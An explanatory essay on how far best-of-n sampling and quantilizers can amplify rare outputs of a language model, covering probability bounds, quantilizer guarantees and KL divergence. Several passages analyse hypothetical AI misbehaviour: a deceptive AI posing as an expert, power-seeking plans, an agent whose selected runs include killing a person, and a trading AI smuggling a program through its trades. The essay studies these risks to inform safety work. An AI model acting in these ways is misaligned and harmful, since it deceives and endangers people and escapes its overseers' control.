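# How far search over a language model's samples can move from its typical behavior

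## Sampling, selection and the claim that the model's distribution is an anchor

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it computes how probable each possible continuation is and generates text by sampling from those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce a faulty proof on one run and a sound one on the next, so a simple way to search for a good answer is to generate many, check them and keep the best.

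Researchers disagree about how far search over a model's samples can move from what the model usually writes. Some argue that the model's distribution anchors the search, because selection can only choose among texts the model was already fairly likely to produce. Others argue that it sets no limit, because the model gives every text some probability and a search with enough samples will find any of them.

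### From next-token probabilities to whole outputs

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. After the words "a man is walking his", a model might give "dog" a probability of 0.8, "bicycle" 0.03 and "refrigerator" one in a million. The exponential function never reaches zero, as *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) explains, so softmax gives every token a nonzero probability.

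To draw a sample, the computer picks one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then predicts the next token from the extended text, and the loop, which Türkoğlu (2026) describes in *Large Language Models*, repeats. It stops when the computer draws a special end token. This procedure is usually called ancestral sampling, a term *Arithmetic Sampling* (2022) also uses. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) works through a different rule, under which the computer always takes the most probable token. That rule gives only one answer per prompt, so there are no alternatives to search over.

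The probability of a whole output y, given a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses the same product with an optional temperature, which divides every score before softmax to make the choice of token more or less random. The prompt and decoding settings such as temperature together determine the probability of every possible output. These probabilities form the base distribution, or prior, from which a search draws.

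A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so any particular page is improbable, even a dull one. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, which would make for very predictable prose, the whole text has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. The useful quantity for a search is therefore the total probability of a kind of output, such as all the texts that correctly prove a given theorem, and it makes little sense to ask whether the search can hit one exact text.

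### Base models and post-trained models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a base model as the product of pre-training, the first stage of training. Post-training then refines that model for particular uses. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) applies the term strictly to models that have had only pre-training. A base model continues text, so if the prompt is an exam question, the most likely continuation may be another exam question.

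Post-training usually combines several methods. Developers train the model further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), push it towards answers that people prefer (preference tuning), and reward it when a program, such as a unit test, confirms that its answer is right (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, sums these up as lessons in form, taste and judgment. These methods can greatly change the probabilities a model gives to different answers. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose single-answer accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand.

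The phrase "what the training text makes likely" describes the anchor only for a base model. Samples from a post-trained model fall near what that model makes likely, which may be some distance from human text. Many of the best-known sampling results come from post-trained models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran their main experiments on instruction-tuned models, then repeated part of the work on base models.

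### Best-of-n

The plainest form of search over samples is best-of-n, which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, define in three steps:

1. Draw n outputs from the model, independently and with the same prompt.
2. Score or rank them.
3. Return the one that comes out on top.

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Name a prime factor of 8051" correctly (83 or 97) once in twenty tries. Four draws might give 7, 13, 83 and 89. Division shows that only 83 is a factor, so the procedure returns 83. Four draws will contain a correct answer about 19% of the time, and twenty draws about 64% of the time, with no change to the model's weights.

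Division here is a verifier, a check that reliably marks an output right or wrong. No such check exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so developers often use a reward model, a second network that has learned to score outputs but makes mistakes. In either case, best-of-n produces a new distribution over outputs, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyzes it as one. At n = 1 this distribution is the original model's. As n grows, the expected score rises and the distribution moves away from the original, though how far it moves is disputed.

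### The case for the anchor

Best-of-n only chooses among texts that the model produced unaided, so it can multiply the probability of any given output by at most n. If the model would write something once in a trillion tries, the best of a hundred samples will be that text at most once in ten billion tries.

A stronger version of the argument concerns the qualities that accompany the feature a scorer rewards. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, asked what reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can contribute to AI safety, and the commenter davidad defended filtering in reply. People judge answers by signs such as an impressive air of careful reasoning. In ordinary human text, those signs tend to accompany coherence and agreement with known facts, and a model that has learned to predict such text keeps some of that correlation.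 Filtering the model's outputs preserves it, but reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing the signs and can break the correlation.

Erik Jenner, another commenter, gave a toy example of the mechanism. The score X and the quality one cares about, Y, are normally distributed and positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 and one draws 1,000 pairs and keeps the one with the highest X, its Y will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose one instead changes the distribution so that a typical draw has an X as high as that pair's. If the change moves only the mean of X, Y does not improve.

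Jenner doubted that this makes filtering safe. He suspected that it looks safer because people never filter hard enough to match what reinforcement learning achieves, and that very strong selection would also break the correlation, since the most convincing answer may well be false. Davidad expected that some answers are both as highly approved and as useful as possible, so the two aims need not conflict at the extreme. Neither offered measurements, but Jenner's doubt shows that the argument depends on n being modest.

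### The case against it

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In the same discussion under Buck's post, LawrenceC concluded that enough sampling will therefore find any text that reinforcement learning would have found. He allowed for two exceptions, rounding errors in the arithmetic and decoding rules that cut off unlikely tokens. Apart from these, on this view, the model's distribution only determines how many samples it takes to find a given text.

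Brown and colleagues write that, with unlimited samples, a model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability solves every problem, but they add that repeated sampling is only practical if it helps at a feasible budget. Their paper's title refers to the monkeys who would eventually type out Shakespeare, which would likewise take an infeasible number of attempts.

LawrenceC wrote that reinforcement learning regularly arrives at sentences to which the original model gives a probability of e⁻³⁰ or less, about one in ten trillion, and nobody is going to draw ten trillion samples to find one. He called his own point about non-zero probabilities super pedantic, but it is correct, and it shows that the anchor cannot be a limit on which outputs are possible. If there is an anchor, it is that the outputs people want are too rare to find with the number of samples they can draw.

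### Possible, likely, recognizable, fixed

Much of the disagreement comes from treating four separate questions as one: whether the output is possible at all, whether it is likely to appear within n draws, whether anyone will recognize it when it does, and whether the distribution stays the same during the search.

A model's support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. If the model runs without a cut-off on unlikely tokens, its support contains every text, so knowing the support doesn't help predict what a search will find. Support matters when something reduces a probability to exactly zero. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases blind spots and distinguishes them from ordinary bad luck, which becomes less likely as the number of draws grows. Drawing more samples from the same source cannot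 remove a blind spot.

Qu (2026) notes in *Primitives and Paths* that a finite number of samples cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) describes a set of problems on which a model had produced no correct answer in 128 attempts. The researchers then drew 1,280 new attempts per problem. On average, a batch of 128 new attempts contained a correct answer to about 19.5% of these problems.

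In practice, a search over n samples can find the kinds of output whose total probability is about 1/n or more. These make up the model's reach at n samples. An output with a probability of exactly 1/n appears at least once in n draws about 63% of the time when n is large. Qu's term for this reach is effective support, and it depends on the decoding settings and the sampling budget. With a large enough budget, it includes both a solution that appears once in five attempts and one that appears once in 100,000, though the second takes far more samples to find.

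The probability of sampling a complete correct solution can be tiny even when each step looks easy. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) assumes that, at each point on a correct line of reasoning, the model takes another correct step with probability at least γ. A twenty-step solution then has a probability of at least γ²⁰. For γ = 0.5, this lower bound is roughly one in a million. For γ = 0.1, it is one in 10²⁰, which is far too small for any sampling budget.

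Picking out a correct sample requires information that sampling does not supply. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, attempt each of 500 software repairs eight times. The eight attempts included a correct patch for 79.0% of the tasks, and a selector with no access to the hidden tests chose a correct one for 76.4%, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. The gap between the first two figures was small on this benchmark, but it depends on how good the selector is. If the selector is poor, a user who receives only one answer benefits little from having a correct one among the samples, even if that happens for a high share of problems.

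The anchoring argument also assumes that the distribution stays fixed. It did in the experiments of Brown and colleagues, where every attempt was independent and used the same prompt and settings. Many search methods instead show the model its failed attempts and ask again. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* models this as an update of the prior, so an answer that was very unlikely on the first attempt may be likely on the fifth. Such a success is not evidence of how far selection can go on its own, and neither are gains from a better prompt or further training.

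### Why the answer matters in both directions

Anchoring a search to a model's distribution holds back all rare outputs, good or bad. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this to a quantilizer, a system that ranks the outputs of a trusted base distribution and returns a random one from the top fraction. If the base is a language model of human writing, a single sample is very unlikely to take over the world, but for the same reason it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Drawing more samples makes the system more capable by reaching less likely outputs. The model may then write as a brilliant biologist on the best day of their career, as a more capable biologist than any now alive, or as a deceptive AI posing as one. The post concludes that the quantilizer's danger grows about as fast as its power.

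A reply to the post disputes its emphasis, arguing that quantilizers only need to be safer than systems that do not imitate human text, and that a worse problem is that the training distribution was never safe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives a technical reason for a related worry about AI systems that a penalty keeps close to a learned imitator of a trusted person. The paper argues that such a penalty roughly enforces the rule "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do", and that the bracketed condition allows whatever the imitator has not learned to rule out. Its remedy is a pessimistic imitator that gives such acts less weight. This imitator may need continuing human help, and in an extreme case it gives every outcome a probability of zero.

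Harmful outputs and brilliant ones also need not be equally rare. If a model writes a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries and a new theorem once in 10¹⁵, a search of a million samples will find about a hundred dangerous answers and almost certainly no new theorem.

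## How much selection can amplify a rare output

The limit on best-of-n follows from elementary probability and holds for any scorer. It applies to kinds of output, such as all sound proofs of a theorem or all answers that contain working malicious code. It depends on the model only through p, the probability that a single draw is of that kind.

### Deriving the factor of n

1. Best-of-n returns one of its own draws, so it can return an output of the rare kind only if at least one draw is of that kind.
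2. A single draw misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one hits with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at most np.

Selection therefore multiplies p by at most n, whichever scorer is used. If the scorer ranks every rare output above all others, best-of-n returns a rare output whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of returning a rare output is lower if the scorer ranks some common outputs above rare ones.

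*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* gives an example in which a model has two equally likely outputs and the scorer prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the second with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 75% for two draws and 99.9% for ten. Because that output starts at one half, its probability can at most double, however many draws there are. In general, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output that starts at p by at most n or 1/p, whichever is smaller.

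For a kind of output with a probability of one in a million, and a scorer that always prefers it, the numbers are:

| Draws (n) | Simple bound (np) | Exact probability that best-of-n returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | no limit | 95% |

If a model produces an output about once in a million samples, drawing ten times as many samples makes the output nearly ten times as likely to appear at least once, up to about 100,000 samples. Past a million, the output is already likely to appear, and extra samples mainly make that more reliable.

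Best-of-n amplifies most outputs by much less than the full factor. The same paper gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular output y, assuming no two outputs tie. Let F be the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score no higher than y but not all score lower, which has probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. When y is very improbable, this is roughly n × Fⁿ⁻¹ times its probability in a single draw.

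Keeping the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws multiplies the probability of the model's top-scoring output by 1,000, and that of an output at the 99.9th percentile of scores by about 370. An output at the 99th percentile becomes about 23 times less likely than in a single draw. Outputs outside roughly the top 0.7% all become less likely.

The bound also applies to averages. If no output becomes more than n times as likely, the average of any nonnegative quantity can grow at most n-fold. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses this to bound the effect of an imperfect reward model. If the reward model's average error in judging which of two outputs is better is ε on the original model's outputs, it is at most nε on the outputs that best-of-n selects. An error of 1% could become as much as 16% with 16 draws, and with 100 draws or more the bound reaches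 100% and guarantees nothing.

### Selection in bits

Selection is easier to compare with surprisal when both are measured in bits. Each bit of surprisal halves an output's probability, so an output with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Picking one of n samples provides at most log₂ n bits of selection, which is about 10 bits for a thousand samples, 20 for a million and 40 for a trillion. Each additional bit requires doubling the number of samples.

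Long texts have far higher surprisals than that. The predictable 200-token text of the previous section, in which each token has a probability of 0.9, has a surprisal of about 30 bits. If the tokens average one bit each, a 200-token answer has a surprisal of 200 bits and a 1,000-token proof has a surprisal of 1,000 bits.

Selection has to make up the surprisal of the whole set of acceptable outputs. The 20 bits from a million samples look misleadingly small next to the figures above, because any page the model writes is as improbable as those figures indicate, even without selection.

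Suppose a proof has a surprisal of 200 bits, and 190 places in it could each be worded in two equally natural ways without harming the argument. There are then 2¹⁹⁰ acceptable versions. If all are equally probable, their total probability is 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, so a search over 1,000 samples will probably find one. If the task is instead to guess a particular random 200-bit key, only one text is correct, and no feasible number of samples is enough.

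LawrenceC estimates that reinforcement learning regularly reaches sentences with a probability of e⁻³⁰ or less under the original model, an improbability of at least 43 bits. Such a sentence is too improbable to find by sampling, but sampling might still find a different one that scores as well. The chance of this depends on the total probability of all the sentences with an equally high score, which is at least that of the one sentence and may be much larger.

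Counting bits also separates the scorer's contribution from the model's. If a computer generates a million samples from a fixed random seed, a 20-digit binary number can identify the one the scorer chose. Everything else in the chosen text came from the model and the random numbers.

### Quantilizers

AI safety researchers worked out the same limit before language models were capable enough for it to matter. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to systems that maximize a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her argument that a maximizer with an incomplete goal may settle on an extreme action its designers would hate. For example, the goal of making money on the stock market gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash.

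Taylor's quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely each one is. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer.

Sampling only from the top fraction q of the base distribution divides the probability of each action there by q and gives every other action zero, except that an action straddling the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the average of any quantity that is never negative, such as damage, can be at most 1/q times its average under the base distribution. If a careful person doing the job causes $100 of unintended damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that person's behavior causes at most $1,000 on average, and a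 0.01-quantilizer at most $10,000. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the damage consists of.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the expected value of a cost that falls only on that action would rise by a factor of more than 1/q. A designer who knows nothing about the costs must therefore apply this limit to every action. The best rule within it raises the highest-ranked actions to the limit until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a quantilizer does.

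Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. A 0.01-quantilizer always returns something from the top 1% of the base distribution, while best-of-100 does so only about 63% of the time, because the other 37% of batches contain nothing that good. However, best-of-100 can be run without knowing where the top 1% begins.

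Another option is to draw 1,000 outputs and return a random one of the best 100. Each draw has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being returned, so a kind of output with probability p is returned with probability at most 1,000p/100, or 10p. This procedure approximates a quantilizer and takes only a few lines of code with a language model as the base distribution, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design one could build.

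Stopping short of the maximum can give better results as well as safer ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers a setting in which the reward signal is wrong in a few of the states an agent can visit. An agent that maximizes this signal goes to the state with the highest reading, which may be a corrupt state worth nothing. A quantilizing agent instead picks at random among all states whose reading is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

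If the true rewards are spread evenly over that scale, the threshold is about 0.97 and roughly 3% of the states lie above it. Even if every corrupt state is among them, corrupt states make up only about 3% of that set, and the rest have true rewards of about 0.97 or more. A higher threshold would give the agent a smaller set with a larger share of corrupt states, and a lower one would add uncorrupted states with lower rewards.

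### Where the cost guarantee fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true value into a stated reward, which the system can observe, and a hidden reward, which it cannot. If the hidden reward is never positive and its average loss under the base distribution is at most k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its stated reward minus k/q. This guarantee no longer holds if the hidden reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

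Suppose 1% of a person's ordinary actions each do 100 units of hidden harm and another 1% each do 100 units of hidden good, so the person breaks even on average. A 0.01-quantilizer whose stated goal happens to favor the harmful 1% does 100 units of harm every time. This stays within the cost bound, which allows average harm, counted without the good, to rise 100-fold, here from 1 unit to 100. But selection has removed the good actions that offset the harm. MIRI's summary also lists this weakness, which may be common because ordinary decisions often have large unforeseen consequences, both good and bad.

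Carey's theorem allows an action to have any hidden cost, as long as the average cost under the base distribution stays small. A reply under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives a stricter condition, that every action's hidden cost must have an upper limit. In practice, Carey's weaker condition may be no easier to meet, because someone still has to estimate the average cost of very rare disasters.

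Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed stated reward: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a game of video pinball. For the robot, the stated reward measured only how far it leaned forward, but the aim was to stay up and move ahead. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, and Carey compared them with plain imitation of all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the stated reward.

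Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers beat it each time. Only the 0.01-quantilizer on the hopping robot did substantially better than plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. These were small networks playing games, so the results provide little evidence about language models, but they show that a guarantee against disaster doesn't ensure improvement over the base distribution.

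### One ceiling for good and bad outputs

Selection at level q can make any output at most 1/q times as likely, whether the output is brilliant or disastrous. This is why *Quantilizers and Generative Models* claims that a quantilizer's danger grows about as fast as its power. The post also argues that a developer would probably do better to train a larger model for longer, because selecting at level q takes about 1/q samples and gains only log₂(1/q) bits.

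Two kinds of answer with the same maximum gain can still gain different amounts. Suppose the scorer in best-of-1,000 puts the brilliant answers at the very top and the dangerous ones at the 99th percentile. The brilliant answers then become nearly 1,000 times more common, while the dangerous ones become about 23 times rarer. The post's conclusion holds when the scorer scores the two kinds alike. That is a realistic worry for its main example, in which the model writes as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist, because a plan that looks excellent and conceals its harm will score at the top and be amplified as much as a brilliant one.

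Taylor thought a variant called targeted impact might allow a gain larger than the risk. In this variant, the designer requires the quantilizer to have a low impact only within a restricted domain. The post says it is unclear where the improvement comes from, since the resulting algorithm looks the same as ordinary quantilizing, and asks readers for an explanation. None of the replies gives one.

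### What the bound takes for granted

The factor-of-n limit is useful only if p is known to be small. Best-of-1,000 raises a probability of one in a billion to at most one in a million, a risk most people would accept for most harms. It raises a probability of one in a thousand to as much as 63%. Ordinary testing often cannot distinguish these two cases. If p is one in 10,000, a thousand test samples will contain no example about 90% of the time, yet a search over 100,000 samples will almost certainly find one.

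Training data from a trusted source does not determine p either, because a model that imitates a trusted person may not have learned to rule out what that person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* makes this argument using algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a computer program can produce a given text. It also reports evidence, from training a language model by reinforcement learning, that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, though it describes the systems of 2024 as too weak to show the failure exactly as the theory describes it.

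A quantilizer can also be unsafe because of its base distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that for most goals, in a sense the paper defines precisely, a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution is at least as likely to pick from a larger set of outcomes as from a smaller one. If most of the plans that would achieve a goal involve gaining power over other people, a random choice from the top fraction will usually involve it too. The 1/q bound still holds, but it only limits how much more likely an outcome becomes than under the uniform distribution, which was already unsafe.

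The probability p also depends on the prompt, so the calculation has to be redone for each new prompt. A prompt that asks for an extremely capable person's answer raises the chance of a brilliant answer before any selection, and may also raise the chance of a harmful one.

The bound np holds even when the draws are not independent, because the third step of the derivation only adds up probabilities. The exact formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ does require independence. A sampler that deliberately spreads out its draws can do somewhat better than independent sampling. For an output with probability 1/n, it could in principle raise the chance of finding one in n draws from 63% to 100%. It still cannot exceed np as long as each draw, taken by itself, has probability p. The bound no longer applies if the model reads its earlier failures, since p then changes from one attempt to the next. The upper bound is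 then the sum of the probabilities of the attempts.

### Repeated selection

The factor of n applies to a single selection. Many systems select repeatedly, for instance by generating several versions of a step in a solution, keeping the best and continuing from there. Each selection multiplies the probability of the chosen step by at most n. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so T selections can multiply it by at most nᵀ. With 16 samples at each of 10 steps, the limit is 16¹⁰, about 10¹², or 40 bits. This requires generating 160 steps, as much text as 16 complete outputs, but selecting once among 16 complete outputs would gain at most 4 bits.

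Suppose a solution needs ten correct steps and the model has a 1 in 16 chance of getting each one right. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a trillion. If a verifier can check every step and the search samples 16 versions of each, a given step has a 64% chance of at least one correct version, and the whole solution succeeds about 1.2% of the time. With 64 versions per step, it succeeds about 85% of the time. This works only if good steps can be recognized before the solution is complete. If only complete solutions can be checked, choosing among partial ones gains nothing, and each complete attempt still succeeds about once in a trillion.

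Language-model researchers use blockwise best-of-n, which selects among samples after each block of tokens. According to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, it generally achieves about the same balance between reward and departure from the original model as ordinary best-of-n, with about a tenth as many samples per selection.

Repeated selection weakens the safety guarantee because the increases in likelihood multiply. Choosing separately from the top eighth of options in each of two games can make a particular pair of choices 64 times as likely as it would be without selection, while choosing once from the top eighth of all pairs can make it at most 8 times as likely. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

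Suppose a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin. Selection can at most double the probability of any one trade. Suppose also that another computer records the trades as zeros and ones, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. By choosing its trades, the AI can then write any program that fits in a million bits. If damage added up trade by trade, it would be at most double that of random trading, but this calculation leaves out any damage the program does.

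Selected outputs can also become training data. A reply under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests feeding a model's outputs back into it, so that what it models as a pretty good biologist's work improves over time. Each round of selection then starts from a base distribution that the previous round has shifted. The post's author was not reassured, since a gradual path could lead from a median human to a dangerous system.

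In long tasks, selection for success can favor a rare harmful act that makes all the later steps easier. A toy game makes the calculation explicit. An AI agent must lay N bricks in a row while a person is in the room, and it fails unless it lays one on every turn. On each turn it draws one of four actions at random:

- a normal brick, with probability 1/4;
- a wobbly brick, also with probability 1/4;
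- an attack that kills the person and also lays a normal brick, with probability 10⁻²⁰, a figure that stands for thorough safety training;
- nothing, with the remaining probability of just under 1/2.

We then keep only the successful runs, which amounts to quantilizing with the successful runs as the top fraction.

If wobbly bricks are as good as normal ones, the attack gives no advantage, and most successful runs stay free of it until the row is about 35 quintillion bricks long. Now suppose the person is clumsy and knocks over any row that contains a wobbly brick. A run can then use only normal bricks while the person is alive, but it can use both kinds once the attack has killed them, so every later turn is twice as likely to succeed. At 65 bricks, more than half of the successful runs include the attack, and at 75 bricks more than 99% do. The attack adds 66 bits to the run's surprisal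 once, and every brick after it adds one bit less than it otherwise would.

The factor-of-n bound still holds in the game. A successful run of 75 bricks has a probability of about 10⁻⁴², so plain best-of-n would need around 10⁴² draws to find one. But an agent that picks the best of four actions on every turn can amplify a run's probability by up to 4⁷⁵, about 10⁴⁵, and a good planner might come close to that limit. The game's assumptions are unrealistic: success is guaranteed, the agent's actions are independent before selection, and the attack's options keep doubling forever. Under those assumptions, though, training would have to push the probability of the attack down to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to keep the person safe through 1,000 bricks.

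## Measuring how unusual a selected output is

The factor-of-n bound applies to a kind of output named in advance, but often someone wants to know how unusual a text is for the model only after a search has returned it. Surprisal, the obvious measure, can be low even for an unusual text.

### Why the most probable text is not a typical one

The surprisal of a whole output is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, so it grows with length. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average surprisal per token. Researchers often report this as perplexity, which *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as e raised to that average, measured with natural logarithms. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, the surprisal is one bit per token and the perplexity is 2.

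Suppose a biased coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads. Each head has a surprisal of 0.152 bits, so the sequence has 15.2 bits, which is a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Each tail has 3.3 bits, and a typical sequence contains about ten tails, so its surprisal is about 47 bits. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they come up 13% of the time. About 94% of the time, the sequence has between 5 and 15 tails and a surprisal between 31 and 63 bits. Sequences whose surprisal is close to the average form what information theorists call the typical set, which does not include the sequence of 100 heads.

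A text can therefore be unusual because its surprisal is far above or far below the average for its length, and selection can push surprisal in either direction. If someone makes 1,000 runs of 100 tosses and keeps the one with the most heads, it will usually have one or two tails and a surprisal of about 18 or 22 bits. Only about one run in 500 has so few tails, but the exact sequence selected is far more probable than a typical sequence.

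### A rank test

A tester can rank the model's possible outputs by any measure of oddness, such as surprisal, distance from the average surprisal, length or the number of rare words, as long as they choose the measure before seeing the selected output. The tester then marks off the oddest outputs until their total probability reaches a threshold a. A single sample is one of these outputs with probability a, so best-of-n returns one of them with probability at most 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

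Selecting one output from 16 draws gives at most a 15% chance of getting one from the oddest 1%. With 1,000 draws, the chance of selecting one from the oddest 0.1% is at most 63%. If the scores are unrelated to oddness, these chances stay at 1% and 0.1%, however many draws there are.

Researchers can estimate how unusual a selected output is by comparing it with a reference sample. For example, if a search has picked one of 16 drafts, a researcher can draw another 999 from the same model with the same prompt and settings. If the search only selected among ordinary samples, each of the 1,015 drafts is equally likely to be the most unusual, so the chance that the most unusual one is among the 16 is 1.6%. If the selected draft is more unusual than all 999 reference drafts, selection alone is therefore a poor explanation. The search may also have changed the prompt or shown the model its earlier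 attempts.

Choosing the measure after reading the draft ruins the test, because every long text has some combination of features that almost no other text shares.

### How far best-of-n moves the whole distribution

KL divergence describes the shift in the whole distribution with one number. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under best-of-n and its probability under the base distribution, with each output weighted by how often best-of-n returns it. It is usually given in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

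No output becomes more than n times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 draws. The formula that researchers usually quote is almost one nat lower, because only the top-scoring output gets the full factor of n. An improbable output's factor is about n × Fⁿ⁻¹, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives

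log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.8 nats for 16 draws and 5.9 nats for 1,000.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that this formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers quoted it as exact. The formula is accurate when every output is very improbable and no two have the same score. A pass/fail scorer violates the second condition because it gives many outputs the same score. If half of all samples pass, selection can at most double the probability of each passing output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

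The same calculation for other pass rates, with 1,000 draws and ties broken at random, gives:

| Share of samples that pass | Chance that best-of-1,000 returns a pass | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | nearly 100% | 0.69 |
| 1 in 10 | nearly 100% | 2.30 |
| 1 in 100 | nearly 100% | 4.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3.71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.56 |

Selection changes little when passes are common. If passes are very rare, best-of-n with 1,000 draws usually finds none and returns an ordinary failure. Drawing until an output passes instead gives a divergence of exactly log(1/w) from the model's distribution, where w is the pass rate, and takes 1/w draws on average. For a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 9.2 nats and 10,000 draws.

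The divergence can also level off and then rise again. The same paper gives the example of a model with five possible outputs, of which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats because best-of-n soon selects the second-best output almost every time. It rises again once n approaches 10,000 and the best output begins to appear.

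To estimate the divergence in practice, the paper proposes a formula that uses ε, the base distribution's probability for the output that best-of-n returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε)

If ε is the model's probability of producing the top-scoring output, the second term is that output's contribution. Best-of-n returns this output with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the term uses the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to ε. The first term covers all lower-scoring outputs. The researcher runs best-of-n several times and averages the results. If ε is much smaller than 1/n, the estimate is nearly the same as the old formula's. If the model produces the returned output 1% of the time, the estimate for 1,000 draws is 4.6 nats, compared with 5.9 from the old formula.

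When ε is the probability of the top-scoring output, the expression is a proven upper bound. In practice the researcher sees only the returned output, which may not be the top-scoring one. The paper conjectures that the average is still an upper bound. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials but has not been proved.

The correction matters most for short answers. In tests on a post-trained Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, the old formula was already loose at about 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". For a long answer, the probability of the exact text is so small that the correction vanishes. This is misleading if the scorer is pass/fail, because different long answers still get the same score. In that case, ε should be the total probability of all passing answers.

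### Win rates and softened selection

Another measure is the win rate, the chance that a best-of-n output scores higher than a single ordinary sample, with a tie counting as half a win. Without ties, the win rate is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to score highest and only one of them is the ordinary sample. Ties can only lower the win rate. If the scorer only gives pass or fail and half of all samples pass, the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large n is.

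The win rate reaches 80% at four draws and 94% at 16. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 adds less than six percentage points but can add about four nats of divergence. A high win rate is therefore a poor measure of how rare the selected output is.

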